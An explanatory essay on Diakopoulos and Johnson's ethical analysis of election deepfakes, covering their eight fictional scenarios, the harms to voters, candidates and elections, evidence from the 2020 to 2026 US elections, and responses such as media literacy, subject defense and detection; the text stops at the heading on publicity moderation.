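# Nicholas Diakopoulos and Deborah Johnson on the ethics of deepfakes in elections

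## The article and its eight election scenarios

A deepfake is video, audio or an image made or altered with machine learning so that a person seems to say or do something they never said or did. In 2019, a little over a year before a US presidential election, Nicholas Diakopoulos and Deborah G. Johnson wrote short fictions about how people might use deepfakes to sway it. The fictions became the basis of a journal article, *Anticipating and addressing the ethical implications of deepfakes* (2021), in *New Media & Society* (volume 23, issue 7).

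Diakopoulos is a professor of communication studies and computer science at Northwestern University. Its School of Communication lists his field as computational journalism, including the use of algorithms in news production. Johnson is an emeritus professor of applied ethics at the University of Virginia. According to a Great Transition Initiative biography, she wrote one of the first computer ethics textbooks, published in 1985.

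According to ViSmedia's *The Real Threat of Fake Faces*, the article addresses two ethical questions: what harms result from deepfakes in elections, and what can limit those harms. (ViSmedia is a University of Bergen project whose researchers included both authors.) Diakopoulos and Johnson answer with a classification of harms and four possible responses, both based on the scenarios.

### Deepfakes and cheapfakes in 2019

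By mid-2019 a user could synthesize a particular person's voice, put one person's face on another's body, or change what an interviewee said on video by rewriting the transcript. ViSmedia's *How can Deepfakes Impact the 2020 US Elections?* also describes Face2Face, a system that transfers an actor's mouth shapes and expressions from video onto a synthesized version of the target's face in real time. The operator can add the target's real voice, an impersonator's voice, or a fully synthetic one.

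Much cruder methods also worked. On May 22, 2019, a website called Politics WatchDog posted a clip on Facebook in which Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, seemed to slur her words. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at Berkeley, told Nichols (2019), in *After doctored Pelosi video, expert warns of unchecked ‘misinformation campaigns’*, that someone had slowed down genuine footage and probably adjusted the audio so that the voice still resembled hers. The clip had 2.8 million views by May 27. Axios' *Altered Pelosi video spreading on social media* (2019) reported that the vast majority of media altered to mislead had so far been extremely simple.

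Such a clip is a cheapfake, misleading media made with ordinary editing. In *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes*, Paris and Donovan distinguish cheapfakes from deepfakes by the tools used, and count lookalikes and relabeled footage among the cheap methods. Diakopoulos and Johnson used the Pelosi clip as an example of low-tech manipulation that found a ready audience. They held that deepfakes would add speed, scale and the potential for personalization. Personalization is the most distinctive of these, because a skilled impersonator could fake one insulting remark by a candidate without machine learning, but could hardly record a separate message for each of several thousand voters.

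### From seven scenarios to eight

The first public version was *How could deepfakes impact the 2020 U.S. elections?*, which Diakopoulos and Johnson wrote for the journalism site Nieman Lab and which appeared on June 13, 2019. It has seven scenarios, each with a short reflection. A draft of the academic article, *Anticipating and Addressing the Ethical Implications of Deepfakes*, is dated October 23, 2019. It went up on the SSRN repository on November 1, and the authors last revised it there in April 2020. The draft's abstract already mentions eight scenarios and matches the abstract of the 2021 article almost word for word, so the authors had evidently settled the outline of their argument before the election year began.

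One scenario in the later version has no counterpart among the seven. A satirical news show covering the primaries sets up a website where visitors use a webcam to control a candidate's synthesized face, with their own voices dubbed and lip-synced. Some of the parodies make serious criticisms and others merely mock. Users download the videos and post them on YouTube, Facebook and Reddit. About 90 percent of viewers in the story recognize the videos as parodies, but a few videos convince some people, and an exaggerated portrayal of a female candidate's approach to health policy goes viral.

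The addition of the satirical show widens the range of scenarios. In the Nieman Lab article, Diakopoulos and Johnson could write that all their situations were ethically problematic because each involved deception. The show's makers don't intend to deceive anyone, and the problem begins only when a joke spreads beyond the audience that knew it was a joke.

The veterans' scenario also changed. In June it was about Seth Moulton, then a candidate for the Democratic nomination. The passage that ViSmedia quotes from the article has the same plot but refers only to "a particular candidate". The reason for the change is not on record, though leaving out the name keeps the story from becoming dated if the candidate drops out. ViSmedia quotes only this scenario and the puppet website. Judging by the numbers, the other six seem to be the remaining Nieman Lab stories, and the authors may have removed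 names from those too.

### Why write fiction about ethics?

The article belongs to anticipatory ethics, the ethical analysis of a technology while its uses and effects are still uncertain. Johnson had worked in this area for years. *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (2017), which she wrote with Merel Noorman for Technology and Society, gives the practical reason for starting early: once designers have made their decisions, some ways of assigning responsibility may no longer be available. In an earlier chapter, *Software Agents, Anticipatory Ethics, and Accountability*, Johnson argued that anticipatory reasoning about liability could influence how a technology develops even if the reasoning turned out to be wrong.

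Brey (2012), in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, distinguishes two ways for ethicists to deal with uncertainty about the future. They can limit themselves to generic qualities that will appear in nearly every application of a technology. For example, people knew early on that nuclear power would produce radioactive waste however engineers developed it. Or they can forecast particular devices and uses and examine those, which raises many more issues but means they will sometimes be wrong. The election scenarios are closer to forecasting. A generic analysis would establish that deepfakes deceive, but would be unlikely to identify the possibility of a forged message about polling places.

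Brey also criticizes an earlier scenario method, the techno-ethical scenarios of Boenink and colleagues, for describing the moral controversies that are likely to break out instead of working out which issues ought to concern people. Diakopoulos and Johnson avoid this problem by using the story to describe events and the reflection after it to assess them ethically. They cite Brey in a later Communications of the ACM column, *What To Do About Deepfakes*, where they argue that technical experts have a duty to look for future uses, including uses by people with bad intentions, even though those uses are uncertain.

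The philosopher Seth Lazar collects several broader objections to this kind of work in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics*: it can feed hype, draw attention away from present harms, and slide into assuming that a technology's properties alone determine what society does with it. He recommends considering plausible extensions of existing systems under existing institutions, and identifying particular hazards without predicting how everything will turn out. The election scenarios largely meet that standard, since Diakopoulos and Johnson confined themselves to the state of the art in 2019 and to familiar candidates, platforms and campaign groups. The objection about present harms applies more strongly, because cheapfakes were the common problem in 2019 and none of the eight scenarios centers on one.

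Diakopoulos and Johnson wanted their scenarios to be plausible, describing what a reader "might reasonably believe could happen". This is a stricter test than possibility but a looser one than likelihood. Van der Helm (2006), in *Towards a clarification of probability, possibility and plausibility*, had complained that people who study the future often use the three terms interchangeably, and argued that keeping them apart gives the work a clearer purpose. Diakopoulos and Johnson's purpose was prevention. They asked readers what could make the plausible less probable, so a scenario that never came true might have been a poor guess or a useful warning. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) used the same criterion in *Anticipating Impacts*, a later survey that collected scenarios from members of the public.

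### The stories

The authors varied six things on purpose:

- the actor (a campaign, a political action committee, a foreign government)
- the motive (to help a candidate, hurt a rival or undermine the process)
- the medium (video, audio or image)
- the phase of the campaign (early or late)
- the channel (e.g., social media, podcasts or chat apps)
- the means of influencing voters, from suggesting corruption or hypocrisy to stirring up a candidate's base or frightening people away from the polls

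The fake video of Elizabeth Warren is probably the kind of case most people have in mind when they worry about deepfakes. In this scenario, Warren and Donald Trump are tied three days before the general election, and turnout will probably decide the result. Trump's advisers want to bring out his base of disaffected white voters, so campaign staff synthesize a video of Warren saying hateful things about white men at a supposed closed-door meeting with members of the Congressional Black Caucus. They post the video, which has the quality of a cellphone recording, on Twitter and YouTube. Within hours, Warren and the others in it declare it a fake, and CNN and MSNBC report that it probably is, but troll and bot accounts keep spreading it. Many of Trump's supporters never learn that it was debunked or do not care, and they vote in record numbers.

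In their reflection on the story, Diakopoulos and Johnson observe that platforms distribute both the lie and its correction, and that correction is hardest late in a campaign. Candidates have always misrepresented each other, but a deepfake makes the misrepresentation look authentic. Diakopoulos and Johnson invented the record turnout, however, so the story shows how a fake could affect a vote but is not evidence that one video would have so large an effect.

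In the Al Sharpton scenario, African American voters across Iowa, Michigan and Wisconsin get emails two weeks before the election that seem to come from their local Democratic Party. Each email greets the recipient by name, gives a polling location and contains a video of Sharpton, the civil rights leader, who also addresses the recipient by name. He warns that someone has been spreading wrong polling locations in the state to disrupt the vote, and he urges the voter to rely on the details in the email. The video is synthetic and the location is wrong, so on election day some voters go to a place where they are not registered, and officials turn them away. The messages are traced to an alt-right group that wants Trump reelected, but only after the election.

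No candidate appears in this fake, and its makers do not need to change anyone's opinion. Diakopoulos and Johnson treat it as an attack on voters' autonomy in exercising their right to vote, and as a problem of consent, property and publicity rights for Sharpton, whose face makes the lie more credible. A plain email could have given the same false address, but the deepfake adds a trusted person who seems to be speaking to one particular voter and warns that voter about the same kind of fraud the message is committing.

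Two of the remaining stories concern fakes that few outsiders would see. In one, a conservative political action committee makes a video of men who falsely claim to have had sex with Pete Buttigieg during his marriage, and uses fake accounts to leak it to closed Facebook groups of evangelicals. Buttigieg does not appear in the video. In the other, a foreign power texts voters fabricated images that show them committing a sex crime, and threatens to release the images if they vote. Diakopoulos and Johnson think few people would probably stay home, but the public would doubt the result because nobody could say how many had.

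Two more scenarios use fake audio. In one, a rival leaks a synthetic recording of Bernie Sanders calling Iowans "hillbillies and rednecks" at a meeting in Nevada. The Sanders campaign has a complete recording of the real event, but the fake still circulates. Diakopoulos and Johnson ask how listeners would know which was real. In the other, CNN airs a clip in which a debate moderator seems to have given Joe Biden's staff the questions in advance. The moderator denies it, but Trump uses the clip to pull out of the remaining debates.

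The veterans' video is the only one of the eight that flatters its subject. A committee supporting the candidate adds an unlabeled, synthesized battlefield rescue to an otherwise ordinary promotional film. Some viewers take the rescue for real footage, and soldiers from the candidate's platoon complain that it exaggerates what happened.

The table uses the candidates' names from the Nieman Lab version.

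| Scenario | Actor | Medium | Target | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppet website | Satirical news show and its users | Video with dubbed voice | Primary candidates | Primaries |
| Veterans' video | Committee backing the candidate | Video, one clip synthetic | Primary voters, in favor of Seth Moulton | Democratic primary |
| Closed-door meeting | Trump campaign staff | Video | Elizabeth Warren | 3 days before the general election |
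| False testimonials | Conservative committee | Video | Pete Buttigieg | 10 days before the general election |
| Polling-place message | Alt-right group | Personalized video in email | African American voters in three states | 2 weeks before the general election |
| Nevada recording | Rival for the nomination | Audio | Bernie Sanders | Before the early primaries |
| Blackmail texts | Foreign power | Images | Selected voters in battleground states | 2 days before the general election |
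| Debate questions | Trump campaign | Audio | Joe Biden and the debate moderator | Morning after the first debate |

Half of the stories fall within two weeks of the general election, when there is least time to correct anything.

### Asking readers what they found plausible

Diakopoulos and Johnson also sought public feedback on the seven original scenarios. In an online form, *Deepfake Election 2020 Scenarios Feedback*, they asked readers to rate each one from 1 ("not plausible") to 5 ("very plausible") and to explain what made it more or less plausible. They also asked what platforms, individuals, journalists, technologists and policymakers could do now to prepare for the scenario or make it less likely. Readers could suggest improvements and leave contact details for later rounds of the project.

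Diakopoulos and Johnson do not appear to have published any results, so how plausible outside readers found the stories is unknown. The ratings would have been hard to interpret anyway, because a reader who gave the Warren video a 4 may have meant that it was likely. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) asked participants to estimate extreme outcomes, such as deaths from further waves of coronavirus in the United Kingdom. Some were asked for "probable" values, some for "plausible" ones and some for "surprising" ones. The first two groups gave much the same values, and only the third gave more extreme ones. This finding may not carry over fully, because the form defined plausibility as how reasonable it was to believe that the scenario could happen, and estimating a number is a different task from judging a story. *Plausibility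 and probability in scenario planning*, by Ramírez and Selin, argues for combining the two ideas instead of choosing between them.

Derbyshire and colleagues also argue that people judge plausibility by what they already know, so using it as a criterion for scenarios tends to keep their thinking close to the past. Three of Diakopoulos and Johnson's seven reflections refer to established campaign practices: exaggerating a candidate's record, misrepresenting an opponent, and having to produce evidence for an accusation of corruption. These precedents make the scenarios easy to believe, but they also mean that the method was better suited to showing how deepfakes might strengthen old tricks than to discovering new ones.

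## Harms to voters, candidates and elections

Diakopoulos and Johnson group the harms of election deepfakes by who or what is harmed. Deepfakes can deceive or intimidate voters. They can damage candidates' reputations or use their faces and voices without permission. They can also undermine the integrity of an election by interfering with voting, and reduce public trust in the result.

The false polling-place message does all these harms, since it deceives its recipients, uses Al Sharpton's face and keeps eligible people from voting. Other fakes do only one kind of harm, and evidence of one kind is little evidence of another. A candidate may have good reason to complain about a fake even if it fooled nobody. Deceiving thousands of people also may not change the result of the election.

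### Deceiving and intimidating voters

ViSmedia's summary of the 2019 draft contains an argument about deception that runs roughly as follows:

1. Voters need true beliefs about the candidates to make decisions in their own best interests.
2. A deepfake induces voters to believe something false about a candidate.
3. A deepfake therefore undermines voters' ability to make those decisions.
4. The same is true of any false information in a campaign, but deepfakes are unusual because they appear more authentic.

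Voting on true beliefs is an ideal that many voters fall short of. In *Deepfakes and Democracy*, the philosopher Cavedon-Taylor (2025) points to research suggesting that people often hold political beliefs to fit in with those around them, and that staying uninformed can be rational because finding things out takes effort. If so, a fake may change fewer votes than the argument suggests. The ethical complaint still holds, because someone who lies to a voter about Elizabeth Warren interferes with that voter's choice even if the voter would have rejected her anyway.

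A fake can also succeed by reinforcing what people already believe. Experts told Poynter (2024) that the AI-generated claims that gained the most traction in the 2024 campaign supported existing narratives. In the Warren scenario, the fake video is likewise aimed at people who already dislike her.

Experiments can test whether deepfakes are more convincing than other falsehoods. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020), in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, used a well-known fake in which Barack Obama seems to insult Donald Trump. The comedian Jordan Peele supplied the voice, and in the full video he appears on screen and reveals that it is fake. Vaccari and Chadwick showed 2,005 people in the United Kingdom one of three edits: a 4-second clip of the insult, a 26-second clip that also left out the reveal, or the full video. They asked whether Obama had ever used those words about Trump. Overall, about 16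 percent said yes and about a third did not know. People who saw the short clips were no more likely to be fooled than people who saw the reveal, but they were more likely to be unsure. Those who were unsure had less trust in news on social media.

That experiment had no written version of the insult, so it could not test whether video deceives people better than text. Barari, Lucas and Munger made the comparison in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (2025). They invented scandals about Warren and presented them to Americans as deepfake video, audio or text. Nearly half of the people who saw the deepfakes believed them, but about the same share believed the audio and text. They collected their data in 2020, so better deepfakes might now have an advantage.

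More recently, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed participants a deepfake of a person confessing to a crime or a moral transgression, and warned some of them beforehand that it was fake. Most participants still relied on the video when they judged the person's guilt, including participants who said they believed the warning. The people in the videos were not politicians, and the experiment was not designed to compare video with text, but the result suggests that a deepfake can influence people even when they believe it is fake.

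The general claim that deepfakes deceive better than older kinds of falsehood has little support. It is more persuasive where the listener acts because of who is speaking. Cavedon-Taylor cites a 2019 fraud in which criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone and got an employee who knew the executive to transfer $243,000 to them. The same request by email might have failed. The Sharpton message relies on the same kind of trust, which a written rumor about a candidate does not need.

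The blackmail scenario relies on intimidation. The voters who receive the fabricated sexual images know they are false but fear what other people will think. The technology for such threats already existed when Diakopoulos and Johnson were writing. In Communications of the ACM, they discuss DeepNude, an app that turned pictures of clothed women into nude images, and argue that its developer bore some responsibility because the harm was easy to foresee. People have since used sexual deepfakes against many private individuals, but there is no well-known case of anyone using them to keep American voters at home.

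### Reputation and persona plagiarism

A fake can damage a candidate's reputation by making them look like a hypocrite, as the recording of Bernie Sanders insulting Iowans would. Such a fake could count as defamation. But ViSmedia notes that American courts have been reluctant to interfere with campaign speech and have divided over whether laws against false campaign speech are constitutional. The courts do not deny that false speech does harm, but they are wary of the dangers of letting the state regulate false claims.

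Diakopoulos and Johnson also identify persona plagiarism, which means using a person's likeness or voice without consent and attributing to them words or acts that are not theirs. Their scenarios show that this is distinct from damage to reputation. The false testimonials about Pete Buttigieg could ruin his reputation although he never appears in the video, while the veterans' video improves the candidate's reputation. Sharpton also comes across well in the polling-place message, at least until someone exposes it, because he seems to be protecting people's right to vote.

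Consent removes the complaint about persona plagiarism but not always the complaint about deception. If the candidate had approved the fake footage of the battlefield rescue, viewers would still have mistaken it for real. Obvious parody prevents deception but still uses the subject's likeness without consent. Diakopoulos and Johnson regard manipulation as less problematic when it is obviously fake, which leaves open how much of the subject's complaint remains.

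In a real example from the 2026 Senate race in Texas, a group called Citizens for Sanity posted six ads over several days with AI-generated content mocking the Democratic candidate, James Talarico. In one, according to PolitiFact, a lifelike Talarico proclaims that "Jesus Christ was a radical feminist" while a woman hurries three children past him. Many viewers would take such an absurd scene for a joke, but even those who know that nobody filmed it may assume that the line fairly summarizes Talarico's opinions, or even quotes him. The ad is a clear case of persona plagiarism, and how much it deceives viewers depends on what they already know about him.

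### Can a deepfake wrong someone without harming them?

Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at Face Value*, counts Diakopoulos and Johnson among the many writers who explain what is wrong with deepfakes by the harm they do, and argues that all such explanations are incomplete. In the paper's main example, which comes from the philosopher Carl Öhman, a stranger makes a pornographic deepfake from pictures a woman has put online. The technology guarantees that she will never find out and that nobody else can ever see the video or learn that it exists. Her reputation, career and state of mind are unaffected, but Kirkpatrick thinks the stranger has still wronged her.

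People have an interest in authority over their own image, including the authority to decide whether anyone may use their face and voice to create new performances. Kirkpatrick compares the deepfake to a forged check. Suppose A owes B £50, and B steals A's checkbook and forges a check for that amount. B gets only what A owed, but it was up to A to write the check.

Kirkpatrick admits that some people don't share the intuition about the private video and may see the video as a technological extension of a sexual fantasy. Kirkpatrick offers no way to settle that disagreement, and aims to explain the wrong to people who already think there is one.

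Persona plagiarism answers part of this objection. It covers the flattering veterans' video, which improves the candidate's reputation but was made without his permission. Diakopoulos and Johnson can therefore say that a subject has a grievance without showing damage to a reputation. But they list that grievance among the harms, and in their ACM column they tie it to misattribution that "exploits or denigrates" the subject's reputation. A video with no audience seems to do neither. Kirkpatrick, who credits the philosopher Adrienne de Ruiter with the phrase "digital persona plagiarism", similarly objects that her account explains why it is wrong to share a deepfake but not why it is wrong to make one.

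This gap matters little for elections, because people make election fakes to show them to somebody. The disagreement about labels matters more. Kirkpatrick holds that a disclaimer doesn't fix the problem, just as admitting to a forgery doesn't make it permissible. An animator may draw a crude caricature of a politician because the drawing is the animator's own interpretation. A deepfake instead processes the politician's features to simulate a performance. On this view, a cartoon of Talarico saying the line about Jesus would be acceptable, but Citizens for Sanity's version would wrong him even with a label across the whole screen.

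That is a demanding position. A skilled impersonator in makeup could deliver the same line and look much the same, and it isn't obvious why Talarico should have a serious complaint about the deepfake but none about the impersonation. Diakopoulos and Johnson's more lenient view of parody seems easier to defend, as long as the audience can tell that it is parody. In their puppet-website scenario, that condition can quickly fail once people repost the videos elsewhere.

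### Damage to elections

A fake can affect an election directly by stopping people from voting, or indirectly by making people doubt the outcome. The blackmail scenario mostly concerns the indirect effect. A general loss of trust is harder to attribute to deepfakes. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), Nate Persily of Stanford said Americans were already losing faith in elite institutions to tell them what is true, and that AI "exacerbates that trend". Growing awareness of fakes can also help politicians dismiss genuine recordings, a problem known as the liar's dividend.

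Cavedon-Taylor thinks most of this worry is misplaced. He calls the expectation that deepfakes will damage elections "the pessimistic view" and names Diakopoulos and Johnson among its defenders. He argues that if pessimists were right, deepfakes should have affected elections by now, and there is no evidence that they have. Over the same period, people used deepfakes to do serious and well-documented harm to individual women, so the technology was already advanced enough to hurt people. He also cites a study by Łabuz and Nehring, which found that attempts to influence voters with deepfakes in ten countries other than the United States during 2023 had little effect on outcomes.

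A pessimist could reply that election fakes have to be believed, which pornographic ones do not, and that the technology isn't yet good enough. Cavedon-Taylor rejects this for three reasons:

- Fake audio is already good enough to fool people who know the speaker, as the telephone fraud showed.
- A video needs to fool only casual viewers on small screens for it to spread.
- A disgusting fake can attach an unpleasant association to a candidate even if nobody believes it.

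His argument is strong against predictions of chaos, which would be hard to miss, but much weaker against smaller effects, which could easily go unnoticed. It also applies poorly to the work of Diakopoulos and Johnson, who described plausible harms in the hope of making them less likely. Most of those harms do not depend on who wins. For example, a voter who goes to the wrong polling place and is turned away loses a vote even if the election is a landslide.

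Cavedon-Taylor's own explanation for the lack of disruption is that politics is already so full of spin, broken promises and lies that voters take little of what they see at face value, and a deepfake can't make things much worse. From this he develops what he calls the nihilistic view, that deepfakes give us a reason not to make politics more truthful, though other reasons may outweigh it. If reformers made politicians more honest, voters would become more trusting, fakes would become more effective, and people would have more reason to make them.

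The argument is weakest in its claim that trust in honest politicians would spread to videos of unknown origin. Cavedon-Taylor accepts that this looks speculative and says he is describing a possibility, not making a prediction. Voters in a more honest political system might just as easily become choosier about their sources. He also considers the objection that reformers could tackle deepfakes at the same time, but replies that dishonest politicians and anonymous fakers call for different remedies. They do, but reformers could still pursue both. And if nearly half of the people in Barari, Lucas and Munger's experiment could believe an invented scandal, cynicism may protect present-day voters less than he supposes.

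### The elections of 2020, 2024 and 2026

Malicious deepfakes were nearly absent from the 2020 election that the scenarios describe. João Paulo Meneses (2021), in *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections*, gives four explanations: social networks took a more active role, legislators passed new laws, the necessary AI was still hard to obtain, and the public was better informed. Meneses argues that warnings in the preceding years helped bring these conditions about. If so, Diakopoulos and Johnson deserve some of the credit, along with others who gave warnings. But deepfakes would also have been rare if campaigns had no need for them. Cavedon-Taylor points out that politicians' claims of a rigged election, which required no synthetic media, led to the attack on the Capitol.

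By 2024 anyone could use an AI generator, so one of Meneses's four obstacles was gone. In January, shortly before the New Hampshire primary, voters received automated calls in which a synthetic version of President Biden's voice urged them to save their votes for November. Tuquero (2024), in *‘Not the AI election’*, calls the episode a flashpoint, and within weeks federal regulators banned AI-generated voices in such calls. It is the closest real counterpart to the Sharpton scenario, since the calls imitated a familiar figure whom the recipients had reason to trust and gave them false guidance about voting. The calls were cruder, with one message for everybody and no personal greeting. Biden won the primary as a write-in candidate, but his win doesn't show how many people stayed at home because of the calls. Diakopoulos and Johnson imagined the same uncertainty in their blackmail scenario.

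Nothing similar happened on a large scale that November. According to Poynter, Daniel Schiff, a technology policy scholar at Purdue University, said that no "massive eleventh hour campaign" had misled voters about polling places and affected turnout. Paul Barrett of New York University added that misleading voters had not required generative AI. Text posts and video taken out of context were enough, much as cheapfakes had been in 2019.

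The 2026 midterms were different, at least in the amount of synthetic material. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, kept a running list of ads generated or enhanced with AI. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) gives the figures up to early September. Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reports the project's October update. After the election, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) gave a higher total and credited it to Poynter.

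| Date in 2026 | AI-made ads identified | Estimated spending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million | Wesleyan Media Project |
| September 4 | At least 164 | Just under $80 million | Wesleyan Media Project |
| Mid-October | 220 | At least $137 million | Greenwood |
| November 12 | Not given | $187 million | Deck |

The $187 million figure may come from the Wesleyan data, but Deck does not say so. In late November, the Wesleyan Media Project's list of releases, *2026 Elections* (2026), had nothing newer than October 30 and no final count of AI ads, so the project's last detailed breakdown is probably the one from September. In that breakdown, 80 percent of the ads came from Republican candidates or groups that supported them, and 11 percent came from the Democratic side. Sixty-nine percent of the ads, which accounted for 78 percent of the spending, carried no disclaimer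 about AI. In October, Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70 percent of AI campaign videos had no disclaimer.

These totals cover more than deepfakes, because the project counted any ad with AI-made or AI-enhanced visuals. An ad with only a synthetic background would count, as would one with a synthetic Talarico. The project also missed ads whose makers hid their use of AI well, and it describes its figures as an undercount. Deck reports an increase of more than 3,000 times since 2024, which implies that the 2024 total was only about $60,000, so almost any serious spending would look enormous by comparison.

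Even so, the growth is a problem for Cavedon-Taylor's argument that political deepfakes were rare because they weren't worth the trouble. By 2026, campaigns evidently thought synthetic media was worth a great deal of money. His claim that such material has little effect is better supported. When Javaid (2026) wrote *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, Republicans had suffered heavy losses and Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, had won his race.

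Talarico's victory is poor evidence that the attack ads had no effect, because he might have won by more without them. Cavedon-Taylor makes the same kind of inference about Ron DeSantis, whose 2023 campaign for the Republican nomination used fake images of Trump embracing the public health official Anthony Fauci. DeSantis dropped out half a year later, but that doesn't show that the images changed nobody's mind. In Texas, the effect of any single ad would have been especially hard to isolate, since advertisers spent more than $112 million on the Senate race between September 8 and September 27 alone. To find out whether a fake changed votes, researchers would have to compare people who saw it with similar people who didn't.

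## Who should respond, and how

Somebody has to decide what to do about a deepfake whether or not it changes any votes, but responsibility is easy to pass around. One person develops the tool, another makes the fake, a company runs the platform where it appears, and thousands of users may repost it. In Communications of the ACM, Diakopoulos and Johnson warn that this can lead to a blame game in which nobody answers for the harm. They hold everyone involved responsible for their actions, and also for failing to take steps that might have prevented the harm.

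The developer of DeepNude, the app that undressed women in photographs, reportedly said he hadn't expected it to go viral, and he later withdrew it. Diakopoulos and Johnson argue that he could hardly blame users for misusing an app he designed for a purpose that inherently objectifies women. They are answering a possible defense of him, that he was thoughtless but not malicious.

Most developers work on general tools and can't foresee every use. Diakopoulos and Johnson think these developers' responsibility is less about blame than about making a serious effort to anticipate how people might misuse their tools. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, already required researchers to discuss the social impact of their work. Diakopoulos and Johnson want technical experts to go further and design tools that are harder to misuse.

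This principle spreads responsibility widely but gives little help in deciding who should do the most. *The Legal, Ethical, and Efficacy Dimensions of Managing Synthetic and Manipulated Media* (Stanton, Kadri and colleagues, 2019) collects memos on the problem for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In one, the philosophers David Danks and Jack Parker argue that platforms bear most of the duty. Ordinary users have much less information and power, so it is arguably unethical to expect them to play the main role.

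Diakopoulos and Johnson's four responses are education and media literacy, subject defense, verification, and publicity moderation. Only the first relies mainly on voters.

### Education and media literacy

Voters who know what deepfakes can do are harder to deceive. They can learn to spot typical flaws or, more generally, to check where a video came from. Journalists, platforms and policymakers can all teach these skills, but Diakopoulos and Johnson think technical experts are essential because they know what the flaws are. For example, early deepfakes had unconvincing eyes, so viewers could watch for odd blinking until newer methods fixed the problem. To keep the advice current, Diakopoulos and Johnson suggest that researchers who publish a new synthesis method always explain how to detect its results. This would help fact-checkers, but it would also show forgers what to fix.

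In *A Warning is Not Enough. Teach Me How to Spot Deepfakes*, Huang and Hu (2025) tested this kind of teaching on people in the United States. Participants received a warning about deepfakes, tips for identifying them, or both, as text, an infographic or a video. The tips made participants better at detecting deepfakes and more confident in their ability. A week later, all groups were still accurate, although some had lost confidence.

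Other results are less encouraging. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues, 2024) cites one study in which teaching people detection strategies made no difference, and another in which warnings led people to assume every video was fake.

Indiscriminate suspicion adds to the liar's dividend, a term from the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron. If the recording of a candidate insulting Iowans had been real, the candidate could have called it a deepfake, and voters who had learned to distrust audio might have believed the denial. According to ViSmedia, Diakopoulos and Johnson recognize this as an unintended consequence of educating the public.

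People can also sincerely doubt a genuine recording. Meneses describes a case in Gabon, where President Ali Bongo appeared in a video after months out of public view. Members of the military thought the video was fake and attempted a coup, but Bongo later confirmed it was real.

Tenhundfeld and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Schiff, Schiff and Bueno in which politicians had more success denying written reports than denying video. Video may become easier to deny as voters see more convincing fakes. Anyone who tests a literacy program should therefore check whether it helps people recognize genuine videos as well as fake ones.

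### Subject defense

Subject defense protects the people a deepfake depicts. A campaign can monitor platforms and debunk a fake soon after it appears, which may limit the damage to a candidate's reputation. But by then people have seen it, and a correction does little for a voter who has already stayed home out of fear. Even a denial within hours may not be enough, as in the Warren scenario.

A campaign could instead try to prevent deepfakes by restricting the available footage of its candidate, since the tools need recordings of their target. Diakopoulos and Johnson think the options for prevention are more limited. One reason is that candidates have to be seen and heard to win votes.

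Their ACM column has a more technical proposal. A person would enroll with a sample photo, video or audio clip and receive an alert whenever their face or voice, real or synthetic, appeared on certain platforms. The platforms would have to supply the data, and somebody would have to address the threat to privacy. The system would probably have caught the Warren video. It would not have helped Pete Buttigieg, who doesn't appear in the false testimonials, or Al Sharpton, whose synthetic likeness reached voters by email. Unlike waiting to debunk attacks, it could alert a candidate to flattering persona plagiarism like the veterans' video.

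The column also mentions Chesney and Citron's idea of a tamper-proof log of a person's life, which could supply an alibi when a fake appeared. Keeping such a log would mean constant surveillance, and the alibi might not be enough. In the Sanders scenario, the fake circulates despite a complete recording of the real event.

### Verification

Verification means establishing whether and how someone synthesized or altered a piece of media. Software or human experts can do this, and Diakopoulos and Johnson favor using both. Verification mainly protects viewers from deception, but it also supports the other responses. A candidate's denial is more convincing with forensic evidence behind it, and a platform must identify a fake before it can label or remove it.

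In their 2021 column, Diakopoulos and Johnson wrote that the best detectors are over 90 percent accurate, but only on familiar kinds of data. Detectors learn from examples and may fail on fakes made with a different method. Lower video quality can also cause errors. The winning program in Facebook's public contest to build a detector missed more than a third of the deepfakes in the test collection, according to a report that Meneses quotes.

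Even a detector that was reliably 90 percent accurate would make too many mistakes to police a platform automatically. Suppose it correctly classifies 90 percent of both deepfakes and genuine videos, and one video in a thousand is a deepfake. Out of 100,000 videos, it would catch 90 of the 100 deepfakes and wrongly flag 9,990 genuine videos. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged videos would be deepfakes.

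Newer detection tools have not removed the difficulty. In *Synthetic Media Policy*, Goodman, Williams and Hendrix (2025) report on a December 2024 meeting of experts, where several participants agreed that the most advanced detection methods took too much time and money to use at scale. Even the best methods could only estimate how likely a file was to be synthetic. One expert thought only about half a dozen companies and research firms in the United States were doing advanced forensic work.

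A detector also can't distinguish parody from deception. It might correctly identify both a parody from the puppet website and the Warren video as synthetic, and a platform that removed everything it flagged would remove the parody too. Diakopoulos and Johnson therefore want expert human moderators to judge intent and appropriateness. A detector can also miss misleading content that isn't synthetic. Goodman and colleagues give the example of a photograph altered only by cropping, which can still badly mislead people.

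A provenance record is information attached to a file about where the file came from and how people have edited it. Viewers can check this record instead of searching the file for signs of forgery. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) develops open standards for these records. Provenance records counter the liar's dividend better than detection does, because a journalist could use them to show that a damaging recording is genuine.

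But technically skilled people can tamper with the records to make a real image look synthetic or a synthetic one look real. A missing record also proves little as long as much genuine footage has none. A guest who secretly records a candidate at a fundraiser, for example, may have only an ordinary phone video. Goodman and colleagues expect businesses that depend on customers' trust, such as insurance and financial services, to adopt the records faster.

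### Publicity moderation

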